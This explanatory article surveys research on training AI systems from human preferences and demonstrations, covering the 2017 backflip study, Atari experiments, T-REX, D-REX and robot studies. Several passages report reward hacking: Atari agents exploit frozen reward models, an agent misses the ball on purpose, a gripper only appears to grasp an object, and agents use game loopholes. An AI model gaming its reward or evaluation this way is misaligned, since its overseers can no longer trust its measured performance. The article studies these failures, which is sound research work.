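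According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), Hopper practised for about 70 hours of simulated time, which took much less real time. The judge compared 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, which add up to 45 minutes of video, or about 1% of the practice.

The OpenAI team also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand. It worked, but they thought the resulting flip was "a lot less elegant". They published the formula, which in words is:

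reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Joint effort here is the sum, over the three joints, of each motor command multiplied by the speed of its joint. The robot gets more reward for spinning faster, and still more for spinning high off the ground. The formula has no term for landing upright or for how the flip looks, but a person comparing clips can consider both without having to quantify either.

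Christiano and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how anyone could engineer a reward for behaviours like these. That was too strong for the backflip, since two hours of work produced a reward function that could teach it. Giving feedback instead took under an hour, which is not a huge saving, and the researchers were judging the elegance of their own robot. The bigger advantage is that the system could learn the next behaviour with the same settings and only about 800 more comparisons from a person.

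A recent drone experiment better shows how much a hand-written reward can miss. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small drone to fly repeated vertical loops. The person who had written a reward for the manoeuvre by hand also judged 1,000 pairs of clips, and the researchers compared each choice with that reward. Leaving out ties, the choices matched the reward on 561 of 924 pairs, or 60.7%, where chance would give about 50%.

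Merk and colleagues conclude that the reward fails to capture qualities such as smoothness and timing. That is probably part of the explanation, but the judge may also have been inconsistent. The clips lasted only 1.25 seconds, and nobody else judged them. Still, after less than five hours of judging and training on the human feedback, the policy could fly the loops on a real 220-gram drone with no further practice. The team then used human comparisons to teach the drone a vertical figure-of-eight, for which they had no reward function.

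Their method also makes more use of disagreement between reward models, giving the policy a bonus for trying things on which its five reward models disagree. When code answered the questions, this version reached 88% of the score that ordinary reinforcement learning got from the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for a standard version of RLHF. These are averages of three runs that varied a lot.

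### Who were the non-experts?

Leike and colleagues presented the 2017 system as one that people "with no technical experience" could teach. They wrote that as little as 30 minutes of feedback from a non-expert was sometimes enough, and gave the backflip as an example of what the system could learn. But according to the paper, the authors gave the feedback for the backflip themselves.

| Task | Who judged | Comparisons |
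|---|---|---|
| Six robotics tasks, including Ant | Contractors | 700 each |
| Two robotics tasks, Reacher and Cheetah | One of the authors | 700 each |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 each |
| Backflip | The authors | 900 |
| Moving on one leg | The authors | 800 |
| Staying level with other cars | The authors | About 1,300 |

The backflip's judges were therefore AI researchers, and their team could write a reward function for it in two hours. They were non-experts only in the sense that they couldn't perform the task themselves, since nobody could control Hopper's joints by hand well enough to make it flip. The experiment is good evidence that people can teach what they can't demonstrate, which was the first aim, but it provides little evidence for the second, that non-experts can do the teaching.

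The contractors are better evidence that non-experts can teach. They knew nothing about the algorithm or the robotics tasks, yet the robots they taught did nearly as well as those that learned from the true reward. But the contractors didn't have to decide what counted as good behaviour, because the researchers had written it down. For Hopper, the first priority was for the middle of the robot to move to the right, and its height was the tiebreaker. For a cart balancing two linked poles, being high for part of the clip and low for the rest was worse than being halfway up throughout. These instructions are close to a reward function in plain English. Even the advantage on Ant came from an instruction to prefer a robot standing upright.

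The Atari instructions left more to the contractors' judgement. They had to play each game for five minutes and then choose the clip in which "better things happen". They also got a short list of what was good and bad in each game, such as shooting enemy ships and getting shot.

The contractors showed that people who know nothing about reinforcement learning can apply someone else's description of a task. The experiments did not test whether such a person could think of a new behaviour and teach it without help. The contractors' instructions include an entry for staying level with other cars in Enduro, so they may have tried to teach this, but the paper credits the result to its authors. Rahtz later taught a car the same behaviour in about two and a half hours, in a simplified version of the game. This shows that the method works outside the original team, but someone who can rebuild the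 whole system has expertise in programming. Merk and colleagues also write that preferences let non-expert users specify new skills, although the judge in their main experiment had designed the reward.

The people assessing the paper were no clearer about the word "expert". The abstract describes the judges as non-experts, but one NIPS reviewer summarised the method as asking "human experts" for their preferences.

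Neither experiment tested whether the judges could assess the work as a specialist would. The 2017 researchers made the robotics tasks easier to judge by eye by removing the reward functions' usual penalty for using a lot of force at the joints, because force doesn't show up on video. Merk and colleagues note the same limitation with drones, where a judge can see the shape of a loop but not how much energy it uses. OpenAI acknowledged that the system is only as good as the judge's sense of what looks right, and had already seen a simulated gripper that only seemed to grasp an object.

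### Why Christiano worked on it

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano describes RLHF as a first step towards a harder problem. Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to make an advanced AI system safe is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, and to train it to do what they rate highly. People might need help from other AI systems to evaluate the actions. Christiano's reasons for having worked on RLHF do not include doing better than human demonstrators.

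Christiano expected simple versions of the plan to run into serious trouble. Consequences are often hard to evaluate, and a system might behave well throughout training and then do something terrible too quickly for anyone to stop it. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to weren't interested in these problems, because they thought the plan would fail for "more boring reasons", namely that human judgements were too expensive to train on.

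The proposed solutions had the same practical problem. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person breaks a hard question into smaller ones and has AI systems help answer them. Both need a system that can learn from a limited number of expensive human judgements, so researchers couldn't try either until the basic version worked. Seen this way, the paper's most important result was that its method needed little human feedback, and the backflip demonstrated this.

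Christiano considered using only code to answer the questions, which would have been enough to show that the method could work with a practical number of answers. Amodei, then Christiano's manager, argued that real human feedback would be more convincing. In July 2017, Amodei told Wiblin that many people at OpenAI doubted that anyone could do useful safety research yet, and that the paper was partly meant to show them it was possible. It persuaded some of them, but others considered it ordinary machine learning research and couldn't see what it had to do with the safety of much more advanced systems.

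Another argument is that the work did harm, because RLHF makes AI systems more useful and so speeds up their development. One commenter on Christiano's essay estimated that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat assistant, had advanced AI as much as around $10 billion of investment would, and attributed most of that to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to copy good conversations. Christiano thought it succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Christiano's "wild" guess is that this work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

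Part of Christiano's defence, given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that RLHF was a simple and natural idea that someone else would probably have developed at some point, so the project mostly made it happen sooner. This makes both the harm and the benefit of the project look smaller. The commenter, however, recalled people saying in earlier discussions that their work on RLHF did make a difference and might well not have happened otherwise. Christiano argues that the work was beneficial because researchers learn more about the hard problems by building the basic system and watching it fail than by debating what might go wrong.

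Christiano wanted to move on to language models straight away and hoped to finish a first version in the first half of 2018. A prototype in mid-2017 wasn't promising enough to scale up, and the team didn't complete its first language project until 2019.

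## Atari games with both demonstrations and preferences

While the language work was getting started, three of the researchers behind the 2017 paper returned to Atari games with new collaborators. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) gave the program both recordings of a person playing and comparisons between clips of its own play. Unlike the 2017 experiments, this one included demonstrations that the program could exceed.

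The researchers expected demonstrations and preferences to make up for each other's weaknesses. Demonstrating a task is more demanding for a person than judging attempts at it, and they thought imitation could never significantly exceed human performance, though results from the chess networks later contradicted this. But a judge can do little with a program's random early play, and comparisons convey only a few hundred bits of information an hour.

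The researchers assumed 750 comparisons an hour, and a choice between two clips carries at most one bit, or less if the answer is predictable. A demonstration records one of 18 possible actions 15 times a second, which could carry up to about 225,000 bits an hour. Much of this is redundant, because a player steering left usually keeps steering left.

More bits about actions don't necessarily mean more information about the goal. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for rewards that are weighted sums of features, comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do. A demonstration shows only that one run is at least as good as others from the same starting point, while a comparison can rank any two runs. The proof concerns what comparisons can establish in total, so it doesn't show how much a person can convey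 in an hour.

### Training in stages

The training combined the two kinds of teaching as follows:

1. An expert game tester played each game between three and nine times, which took from about 12 minutes to 84 minutes per game.
2. The policy learned to copy the tester.
3. The policy played the game, and software cut its play into clips of 25 steps, or 1.7 seconds. A judge compared 500 randomly chosen pairs.
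4. The reward model trained on these comparisons. The policy then went through the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the model.
5. The policy practised for 100,000 steps, the judge compared some new clips, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. This stage repeated 500 times, for a total of 50 million steps.

The learning algorithm came from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017). It estimates how much reward will follow from each possible action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. In situations from the demonstrations, it also incurs a penalty unless its estimate for the tester's action is higher than for every other action by a fixed margin. New experiences eventually replace the program's oldest ones in memory, but the demonstrations are kept permanently.

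In some experiments, software automatically generated 1,000 extra comparisons by matching each clip from the first 500 pairs with a random clip from the demonstrations and recording the demonstration as better. This is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. The labels are usually right because a program's first attempts tend to be worse than an expert's play.

*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) extends this idea by ranking good demonstrations above everything the program does, including its later behaviour. In tests with simulated teachers and limited feedback, this method did better than first learning a reward from demonstrations and then refining it with preferences. But the ranking becomes false if the program outperforms its demonstrator. The labels in the Atari experiment avoid this problem because they cover only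 early attempts.

Ibarz and colleagues ran experiments on nine games, using 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 comparisons. Six of the games had appeared in the 2017 paper, and the other three (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye) are hard to explore. In most experiments, the judge was code that compared clips by their true game score. In a smaller set, human contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning judged the clips instead. The contractors were non-experts in that they couldn't program a reward, while the demonstrator was an expert at playing games.

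### Beating the copy and beating the player

The table shows the scores with 6,800 comparisons made by code plus the automatic labels. The last column shows the same algorithm's scores when it had access to the true game score.

| Game | Worst to best demonstration | Imitation only | Demonstrations and preferences | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 12,594 to 19,844 | 366 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
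| Breakout | 17 to 79 | 3.5 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 383 to 803 | 135 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 35,155 to 99,320 | 5,903 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 32,300 to 34,900 | 576 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −12 to 0 | −20.4 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 70,375 to 74,456 | 43,048 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 80,700 to 99,450 | 5,134 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 56,510 to 101,120 | 196 | 500 | 12,400 |

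By these figures, the method beat imitation in all nine games. The paper also gives two lower counts, for different conditions. The seven wins in its abstract are with only about 1,000 comparisons, and the eight in its results section, all but Private Eye, are without automatic labels. The imitation scores come from *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, which used the same recordings but separate training runs. The separate runs matter most for Private Eye, the only close result.

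Imitation was a weak baseline, though. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, it did worse than the demonstrator in all 42 games. The network had little recorded play to learn from, and in most games it couldn't correctly predict all of the player's actions even in the recordings it had trained on.

The method beat the demonstrator much less often. Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance in Pong and Enduro, where the program's average score was higher than the best demonstration. In Breakout, its average of 85 also passed the best demonstration, 79. They may have left Breakout out because its scores varied a lot between runs. In the other six games, the program scored below the worst demonstration, though only slightly in Hero.

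"Superhuman" here means better than one game tester, who was not good at every game and lost to the built-in opponent in Pong by an average of 8 points. The demonstrations contributed little to these wins. With 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations, the program scored 19 in Pong, 1,600 in Enduro and 100 in Breakout, at least as well as it did with demonstrations in all three games. It exceeded the tester because it was trained to maximize a reward, and in these games it could learn how to do so without being shown.

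The program often does much worse than its demonstrator. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) attributes this to the margin penalty, which favours the demonstrator's actions over alternatives that may be better. This can only be part of the explanation, because when Ibarz and colleagues gradually removed the penalty during training, scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

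In five of the six games, the same algorithm fell short of the worst demonstration even with the true score, so the learned reward isn't the main problem there. The exception is Hero, where the program surpassed the best demonstration with the true score. The comparison also puts the learned reward at a disadvantage, because the judge saw at most 340,000 of the 50 million steps, less than 1%.

In Seaquest, using the learned reward did hurt performance a lot. The player commands a submarine that must surface for air, and the program never learned to surface. As in 2017, the researchers had hidden the ends of games from it and replaced them with a small penalty. Staying underwater gave the program extra time to shoot enemies, which more than made up for the penalty. The comparisons also didn't show how much more it is worth to collect all the divers and bring them to the surface, because choices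 don't record how strong a preference is.

### When being shown the way matters

In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the program made no progress from preferences alone. Points are so rare in these games that most pairs of clips contain none, and the judge can only call a tie. Better judging wouldn't have solved this. In *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, a similar program that saw the true score but had no demonstrations averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye, because it couldn't learn from points it never reached. A demonstration takes the program to places where it can score, which gives the judge different outcomes to compare.

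Demonstrations also helped in two less extreme cases. In Hero, extra comparisons did not help without demonstrations. In Q*bert, the program did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons than with 6,800 comparisons alone.

A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, made a significant difference, and half did about as well as the full set. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. At their rate of 750 comparisons an hour, 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours, so even the longest set of demonstrations took much less time.

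A reviewer for NeurIPS 2018, which accepted the paper, asked whether the judges' time would have been better spent on more demonstrations. The experiments did not test this directly, but the second half of the demonstrations added so little that more would probably not have helped much.

In Private Eye, training on preferences without the automatic labels made the program much worse than plain imitation. This is probably because the reward model was trained mostly on ties and learned little about which play was good, so optimizing for its reward led the policy away from the competent play it had copied. The automatic labels trained the reward model to give higher rewards to situations like those in the demonstrations. They also improved the scores in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

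### When the demonstrations are poor

The same labels did harm in Breakout. Strong players break through one side of the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and destroys many blocks. The tester never did this, so the labels trained the reward model to give higher rewards to weaker play.

In Enduro, every use of the demonstrations hurt performance. The program could easily outdrive the tester, but the demonstrations stayed in its memory and the margin penalty kept pushing it towards the tester's choices. Extra comparisons raised its score only when it had no demonstrations. Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers questioned keeping demonstrations permanently when they might be poor.

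Rohin Shah made a similar criticism in the Alignment Newsletter, and was surprised that the method gave demonstrations priority, since people are probably more reliable as judges than as players. Shah suggested using demonstrations as much as possible, but following preferences when a conflict between the two is detected. That would suit Enduro but could hurt performance in Private Eye, where the demonstrations were the better guide, so the program would also need a way to estimate how reliable each source was.

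### Judges who tried to steer

These tests measured success by game score, so code that could read the score had an advantage over a human judge. In most games, the contractors' comparisons worked about as well as the code's. They worked better in Beamrider and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

Ibarz and colleagues had thought people might do *better* in games that are hard to explore, because they could encourage promising behaviour before it earned any points, as they had in Enduro in 2017. The contractors seemed to prefer clips in which the program explored in particular directions. But their choices created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the program got stuck repeating something useless.

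Suppose a judge always prefers clips in which the character is heading for a ladder. The judge wants to encourage the character to climb it, but the reward model may learn to reward being near the ladder, whether or not the character climbs. The program can then collect reward indefinitely by staying there.

The contractors' answers also differed from the game score in simpler ways. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized the program for dying, which doesn't lower the game score, and it became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The program could therefore sometimes get more reward by missing the ball on purpose, because play restarted with an easy hit.

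The contractors made mistakes in 5% to 10% of comparisons. The researchers tested the effect of such mistakes by programming the code to give some wrong answers. Errors at this rate did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

These results matter more than the simulated ones for tasks that have no score, where only a person can judge. They show that recognizing good play is not quite enough to teach it, because the judge must also avoid rewarding steps towards the goal as if they were the goal. Demonstrations guided exploration more safely because they showed the program a complete route. Still, in Enduro the trained programs beat the tester in every condition, including those with human judges.

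### Freezing the reward model

By the end of a successful run, the reward model has learned from thousands of comparisons. To test whether it could then be used without further feedback, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it and used it to train a new program from scratch.

The new program did not do significantly better in any game than one trained with continuing feedback, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. As training went on, the model's predicted reward rose sharply while the true game score collapsed. The researchers could measure this reward hacking because they had the true score for comparison.

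Some of the loopholes came from timing errors in the reward model, which was fairly accurate over long stretches of play but less accurate at single moments. For example, it might give a reward just before the character picks up an object. This makes no difference over a normal game, but a program can exploit the error by approaching the object repeatedly, collecting the reward each time without picking it up.

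The frozen reward model had learned from comparisons spread over an entire successful run, whereas the one in the 2017 Pong test had learned only from early clips. The frozen model still failed in three games, probably because the new program found situations that the first one had never visited. Scores sometimes dipped temporarily even with continuing feedback, but the researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models.

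*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) concluded that continuing feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which reproduces this result, is more cautious about harder tasks. It says that possibly the greatest weakness of the approach is the open question of whether better reward models can overcome such problems in practice.

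A later test with language models supports the caution. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting new comparisons, retraining the reward model and retraining the policy, with a larger model in place of human judges. The gap between the learned reward and the judge's own score tended to shrink with each round, especially when the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far, as in the Atari experiment. But most versions improved little after the third round, and some exploitation of the reward model remained after the fourth. The Atari reward models were updated 500 times, so more frequent feedback might have narrowed the gap further.

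## Ranked poor demonstrations in games and robotics

In most of the Atari games, the program played much worse than the tester who had demonstrated them. Other researchers set out to beat the demonstrator, usually starting from much worse demonstrations. They reasoned that a learner can still infer what the demonstrator was trying to do from a poor demonstration, as long as it has some other information about which behaviour is better.

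### Knowing good from bad in advance

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) improved on a method that Abbeel and Ng published in 2004. The older method assumes that the unknown reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a car's speed, how well it avoids collisions and whether it stays on the road. The learner looks for a policy with the same feature totals as the expert's, which therefore earns about the same reward whatever the weights are. Syed and Schapire point out that the learner does almost as well as the expert, "but also almost as badly".

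They assumed that the learner also knows the sign of each feature. It knows that speed is good, for example, but not how much speed is worth compared with avoiding a collision. The learner then plays a game against an imaginary opponent. The learner chooses a policy, and the opponent chooses the weights that make this policy look worst next to the expert's. The value of the game is:

v = max over policies of [min over weights of (learner's reward − expert's reward)]

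The learner can always match the expert, so v is never negative. If some policy achieves more of every feature than the expert does, v is positive, and the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

Syed and Schapire tested this on a simulated three-lane highway. One expert drove at top speed and hit other cars 1.1 times a second. The older method copied both the speed and the collisions, while the new one drove just as fast but hit cars 0.5 times a second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Given this expert's demonstrations, the new method drove at medium speed and never hit a car or left the road.

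The method got the same results with no expert at all, so the bad expert's demonstrations contributed nothing. The improvement came from the programmer's knowledge that speed is good and crashes are bad. A programmer who isn't sure about a feature can include both the feature and its opposite. But if every feature is paired this way, v falls to zero and the method goes back to copying the expert.

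### Extrapolating from a ranking

It is hard to list the good and bad features of a task when the learner sees only pixels. A ranking of the demonstrations can provide similar information. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* introduced a method called T-REX, which has two steps:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best, and a network learns a reward that gives higher totals to higher-ranked runs. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the totals into predicted preferences.
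2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy to maximise this reward, with no further feedback.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal. T-REX instead infers one that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, so even the best demonstration can be poor.

Suppose a robot runs 10, 20 and 30 metres in three demonstrations, and a person ranks the longer runs higher. A reward of 0.1 points per metre fits the ranking, with scores of 1, 2 and 3. It predicts that people will prefer the 30-metre run to the 20-metre run 73% of the time. Under the same reward, a 60-metre run would score 6. If the robot is physically able to run that far, reinforcement learning may find a way to do it, and the robot will then go twice as far as in the best demonstration. A robot that copied all three runs would go about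 20 metres.

But suppose the robot also leaned forward more in the longer runs, by 5, 10 and 15 degrees. A reward of 0.2 points per degree gives the runs the same scores of 1, 2 and 3. It therefore makes the same predictions and has the same loss, so the ranking gives no reason to choose the distance reward over the lean reward. A policy trained on the lean reward could earn 18 points by lying face down, at 90 degrees, at the starting line.

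A demonstration that failed in a different way would help. If the robot in a fourth run leaned 20 degrees and fell over after 5 metres, the person would rank that run last, but the lean reward would give it 4 points, more than any other run. Training would then push the network away from the lean reward. Feedback during practice could also correct the mistake, as it did in the earlier Atari experiments, but T-REX stops updating its reward before practice begins.

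### How far T-REX got

Most of the T-REX demonstrations came from programs that the researchers had partly trained by reinforcement learning. The researchers ranked these demonstrations by their true scores, so these experiments involved no human judgement.

Performance on simulated robots was measured by distance travelled. Half-Cheetah went 46.9 units when its best demonstration went 12.5, and 143.4 when its best went 89.9. Hopper improved from 8.0 to 15.8, nearly matching the 15.9 that ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward. The four-legged Ant did worse. It went 4.9 units against 1.6 for some very poor demonstrations, but only 7.3 when the best demonstration went 54.6. Ant's learned reward did not track the true one closely. Training for all three robots also included a hand-written penalty for using a lot of force at the joints.

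For each of eight Atari games, T-REX had 12 demonstrations, which make only 66 pairs. To get more training data, the researchers cut the demonstrations into short clips and assumed that a clip from a better demonstration was better than a clip from a worse one. (Short clips did not work in Enduro, so for that game they removed some of the frames and compared full-length demonstrations.) They then repeated the experiment with rankings from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The workers read a brief description of each game's goal and chose the better of two videos. The researchers collected six answers for each comparison and used the most common one.

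| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX with the true ranking | T-REX with the workers' ranking | Pairs the workers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 | 63% |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 | 88% |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 | 80% |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 | 76% |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 | 80% |
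| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 | 85% |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games with the true ranking and in five with the workers' ranking. The second result is good evidence for teaching by non-experts, because the workers neither wrote a reward nor played the games. But each score is from the best of three training runs, which would be harder to identify without access to the true score.

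The way the researchers chose clips may also help explain why T-REX did well in Beam Rider even though the workers got more than a third of the pairs wrong. The researchers never started the clip from the better run earlier in the game than the other clip, partly to encourage rewards that rise as the game progresses. In Enduro, where they didn't use short clips, the workers were only slightly better than chance and T-REX scored almost nothing.

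T-REX's demonstrations were also easy to beat. Those in the 2018 Atari experiment scored 38 times as high on average. T-REX's score of 3,336 in Beam Rider is about a quarter of the 2018 game tester's worst score, and its 747 in Seaquest is just over 1% of the tester's worst. Breakout was the only game in which T-REX beat both its own demonstrations and the tester's best score.

A smaller test used recordings of novice human players, again ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best novice in three of the five games. In Video Pinball, for example, it scored 20,000 against the best novice's 4,210. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best novice scored 2,600, and in Ms. Pac-Man it scored less than half as much as the best novice. Both of these games require the player to find a way through a maze while balancing several objectives.

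Some of the learned rewards resembled the lean reward in the running example. In Pong, T-REX learned a reward that favored long games without a clear winner. In Q*bert, its reward predicted the true score poorly, yet the program did extremely well by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appeared in none of the demonstrations. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the reward captured what the demonstrator was trying to do.

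### Making a ranking out of noise

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) removed the need for anyone to rank the demonstrations. Its method, D-REX, first trains a policy by behavioural cloning, then replaces some of the policy's actions with random ones to make it perform worse. A policy that acts randomly 75% of the time should do worse than one that acts randomly 25% of the time, so D-REX ranks behaviour by the amount of noise. The rest of the method is the same as T-REX.

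In the Atari tests, D-REX turned 10 demonstrations into 100 ranked runs, 20 at each of five noise levels. It beat the best demonstration in eight of nine Atari and simulated robotics tasks, scoring 77% higher on Hopper and more than five times as high on Half-Cheetah. The exception was Pong, where it averaged −9.5 against a best demonstration of 14. Its score of 22,544 in Q*bert came from a known loophole that allows almost unlimited points. Without Q*bert, its average improvement over the best demonstration in Atari was 39%.

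Because noisy runs often end early, D-REX might only have learned to reward staying alive. To check this, Brown and colleagues trained another program by giving it one point for every moment it survived. D-REX did better in every game except Pong.

None of the gain came from human judgement, since the demonstrators were partly trained programs and the ranking was automatic. The ranking relied instead on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) objects that this may not hold in more complex tasks. For instance, a robot that has learned to push against a wall might do better with a few random movements.

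### When improvement is guaranteed

Brown and colleagues also proved a condition under which a learned reward is certain to produce a policy that beats the average demonstration:

J(best policy) − J(demonstrations) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

J is the total true reward, with later rewards counting for slightly less, as set by the discount factor γ, a number just below 1. ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error in the learned reward in any situation. In the proof, the learned reward is a weighted sum of features, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. ε_Φ is the largest difference, across all features, between the learned policy's total for a feature and the best policy's total for it.

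The guarantee holds only if the demonstrations leave more room for improvement than the learner can lose through imperfect training and errors in the reward. Suppose γ is 0.99, the best possible policy earns 90 points and the demonstrations average 60. If the reward is never wrong by more than 0.1, its errors can lower the score by at most 2 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 20 points. If imperfect training can lose another 5 points (ε_Φ = 5), the total possible loss is 25 points. This is less than the 30 points of room, so the policy is guaranteed to beat the average demonstration. If the demonstrations averaged 70, there would be only 20 points of room and no guarantee. The same proof applies to the best demonstration if its score replaces the average.

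The condition explains why poor demonstrators are easier to beat, but it is hard to use because it depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know, and on the largest error in any situation, including those that no demonstration contains. For example, the lean reward fits the three runs perfectly but is badly wrong about a robot lying on its face. A policy can still beat its demonstrations even when the condition fails.

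Rankings also can't distinguish between demonstrators who are equally good overall but skilled at different things. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead have someone state a limit on how far each demonstrator could fall short of the best possible score. The learner then discards every reward that contradicts one of these limits. For example, if a demonstrator is supposed to be within 0.1 of the best possible score, the learner discards any reward under which they fall 0.3 short.

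Kim and colleagues prove that this can recover suitable rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as the demonstrators' limits together rule out the wrong rewards. They construct cases in which ranking methods like T-REX and D-REX keep making a substantial error, while their own method's possible error shrinks towards zero. Their experiments on small grid worlds and language models agreed with the theory.

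The method still relies on human judgement, though, and probably on a harder kind than ranking. A person may easily see that one run is better than another but have little idea how far either is from perfect. If they set too strict a limit on that distance, the learner will reject the correct reward.

### People who struggle with the controls

Many people know exactly what they want a robot to do but can't get the robot to do it. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues studied this in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), using Fetch, a robot with a seven-jointed arm. They asked 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics, to teach the arm to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and staying close to the table. The participants steered the arm from a keyboard.

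Each person taught the robot once by giving five demonstrations, from which it inferred a reward by inverse reinforcement learning, and once by giving one demonstration and then answering 15 questions about which of two movements they preferred. The researchers chose these numbers because the two methods learned the reward about equally well in simulation. They then trained a policy on each reward and showed the participants both policies running on the real arm, in a slightly different layout.

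The participants thought the robot taught with preferences did the task better, and they would rather use that system again. Both differences were statistically significant. The robot taught only by demonstration often didn't try to reach the target, because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle.

Several people complained about the controls. One wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot," and another blamed not being "kinetically gifted". Yet they did not rate the system with preferences as significantly easier to use. The computer took about 45 seconds to prepare each question, so 15 questions meant more than 11 minutes of waiting. One person also found the questions tricky to understand. In a later test with 12 people on the same robot, Bıyık and colleagues chose questions partly by how hard they were to answer, and people found them easier.

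This study gives better evidence about non-experts than the tests with partly trained programs, because real people taught a real robot. But it doesn't show that the robot exceeded their demonstrations. The participants compared two trained robots with each other, not with their own attempts at the keyboard. They had also taught the robots they were judging. The researchers had already chosen the relevant features, such as the arm's height and its distance from the obstacle, so the participants' answers were needed only to set the weights.

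Ranking can be difficult for beginners too. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Progress Did I Make?*, asked 40 passers-by in a university building to steer a robot arm that added toppings to ice cream. The demonstrations contained steering errors and detours where people were trying things out. Yu and colleagues argue that untrained people find it extremely hard to compare such attempts, especially incomplete ones. They suggest instead asking people how much of the task is done, on a scale from 0 to 100.

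In an online test, people watched a robot make tea. One group rated its progress, and the other rated quality, meaning how well it was doing. When the robot dropped the cup at the start and carried on without it, the average rating was 91 for quality at the last step but only 23 for progress. When it dropped the cup onto the table but still finished, the average progress rating was 89, almost the same as for a perfect run. A reward model trained on the quality ratings could therefore learn that finishing without a cup is fine.

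### Robots that practise

Recent robot systems usually start by copying many demonstrations, then improve through practice. Physical Intelligence's π∗0.6, for example, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained the model first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, then on demonstrations of each task, such as folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

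The robot then practised. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and an expert operator sometimes took over to correct a mistake. A second network learned from all the attempts to predict how many steps remained until success, with a large penalty for failure. The researchers used these predictions to judge each action. If the network predicts 100 more steps, and 10 steps later it predicts 80, the robot has gained 10 steps on the first prediction. If it predicts 95, the robot has lost 5. The researchers marked an action positive if its gain was above a threshold and negative otherwise, but marked all the human corrections positive. The policy trained on everything, including the bad actions, with the marks as an extra input. When the robot was working, this input was always set to "positive".

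On the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Amin and colleagues say they want robots to become faster and more reliable than people operating them remotely. But they compared π∗0.6 with earlier versions and other training methods, not with the human operators, so these gains don't show that the model outperforms its demonstrators.

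The final system learned from both its own practice and the corrections, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much each contributed. The researchers say that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and help the robot find things it would not have tried. Interrupting a robot is disruptive, and even experts can't easily use corrections to make it faster. The extra speed therefore probably came mostly from practice and from a hand-written rule that subtracts one point for every step. Human judgement mattered mainly in deciding which attempts had succeeded.

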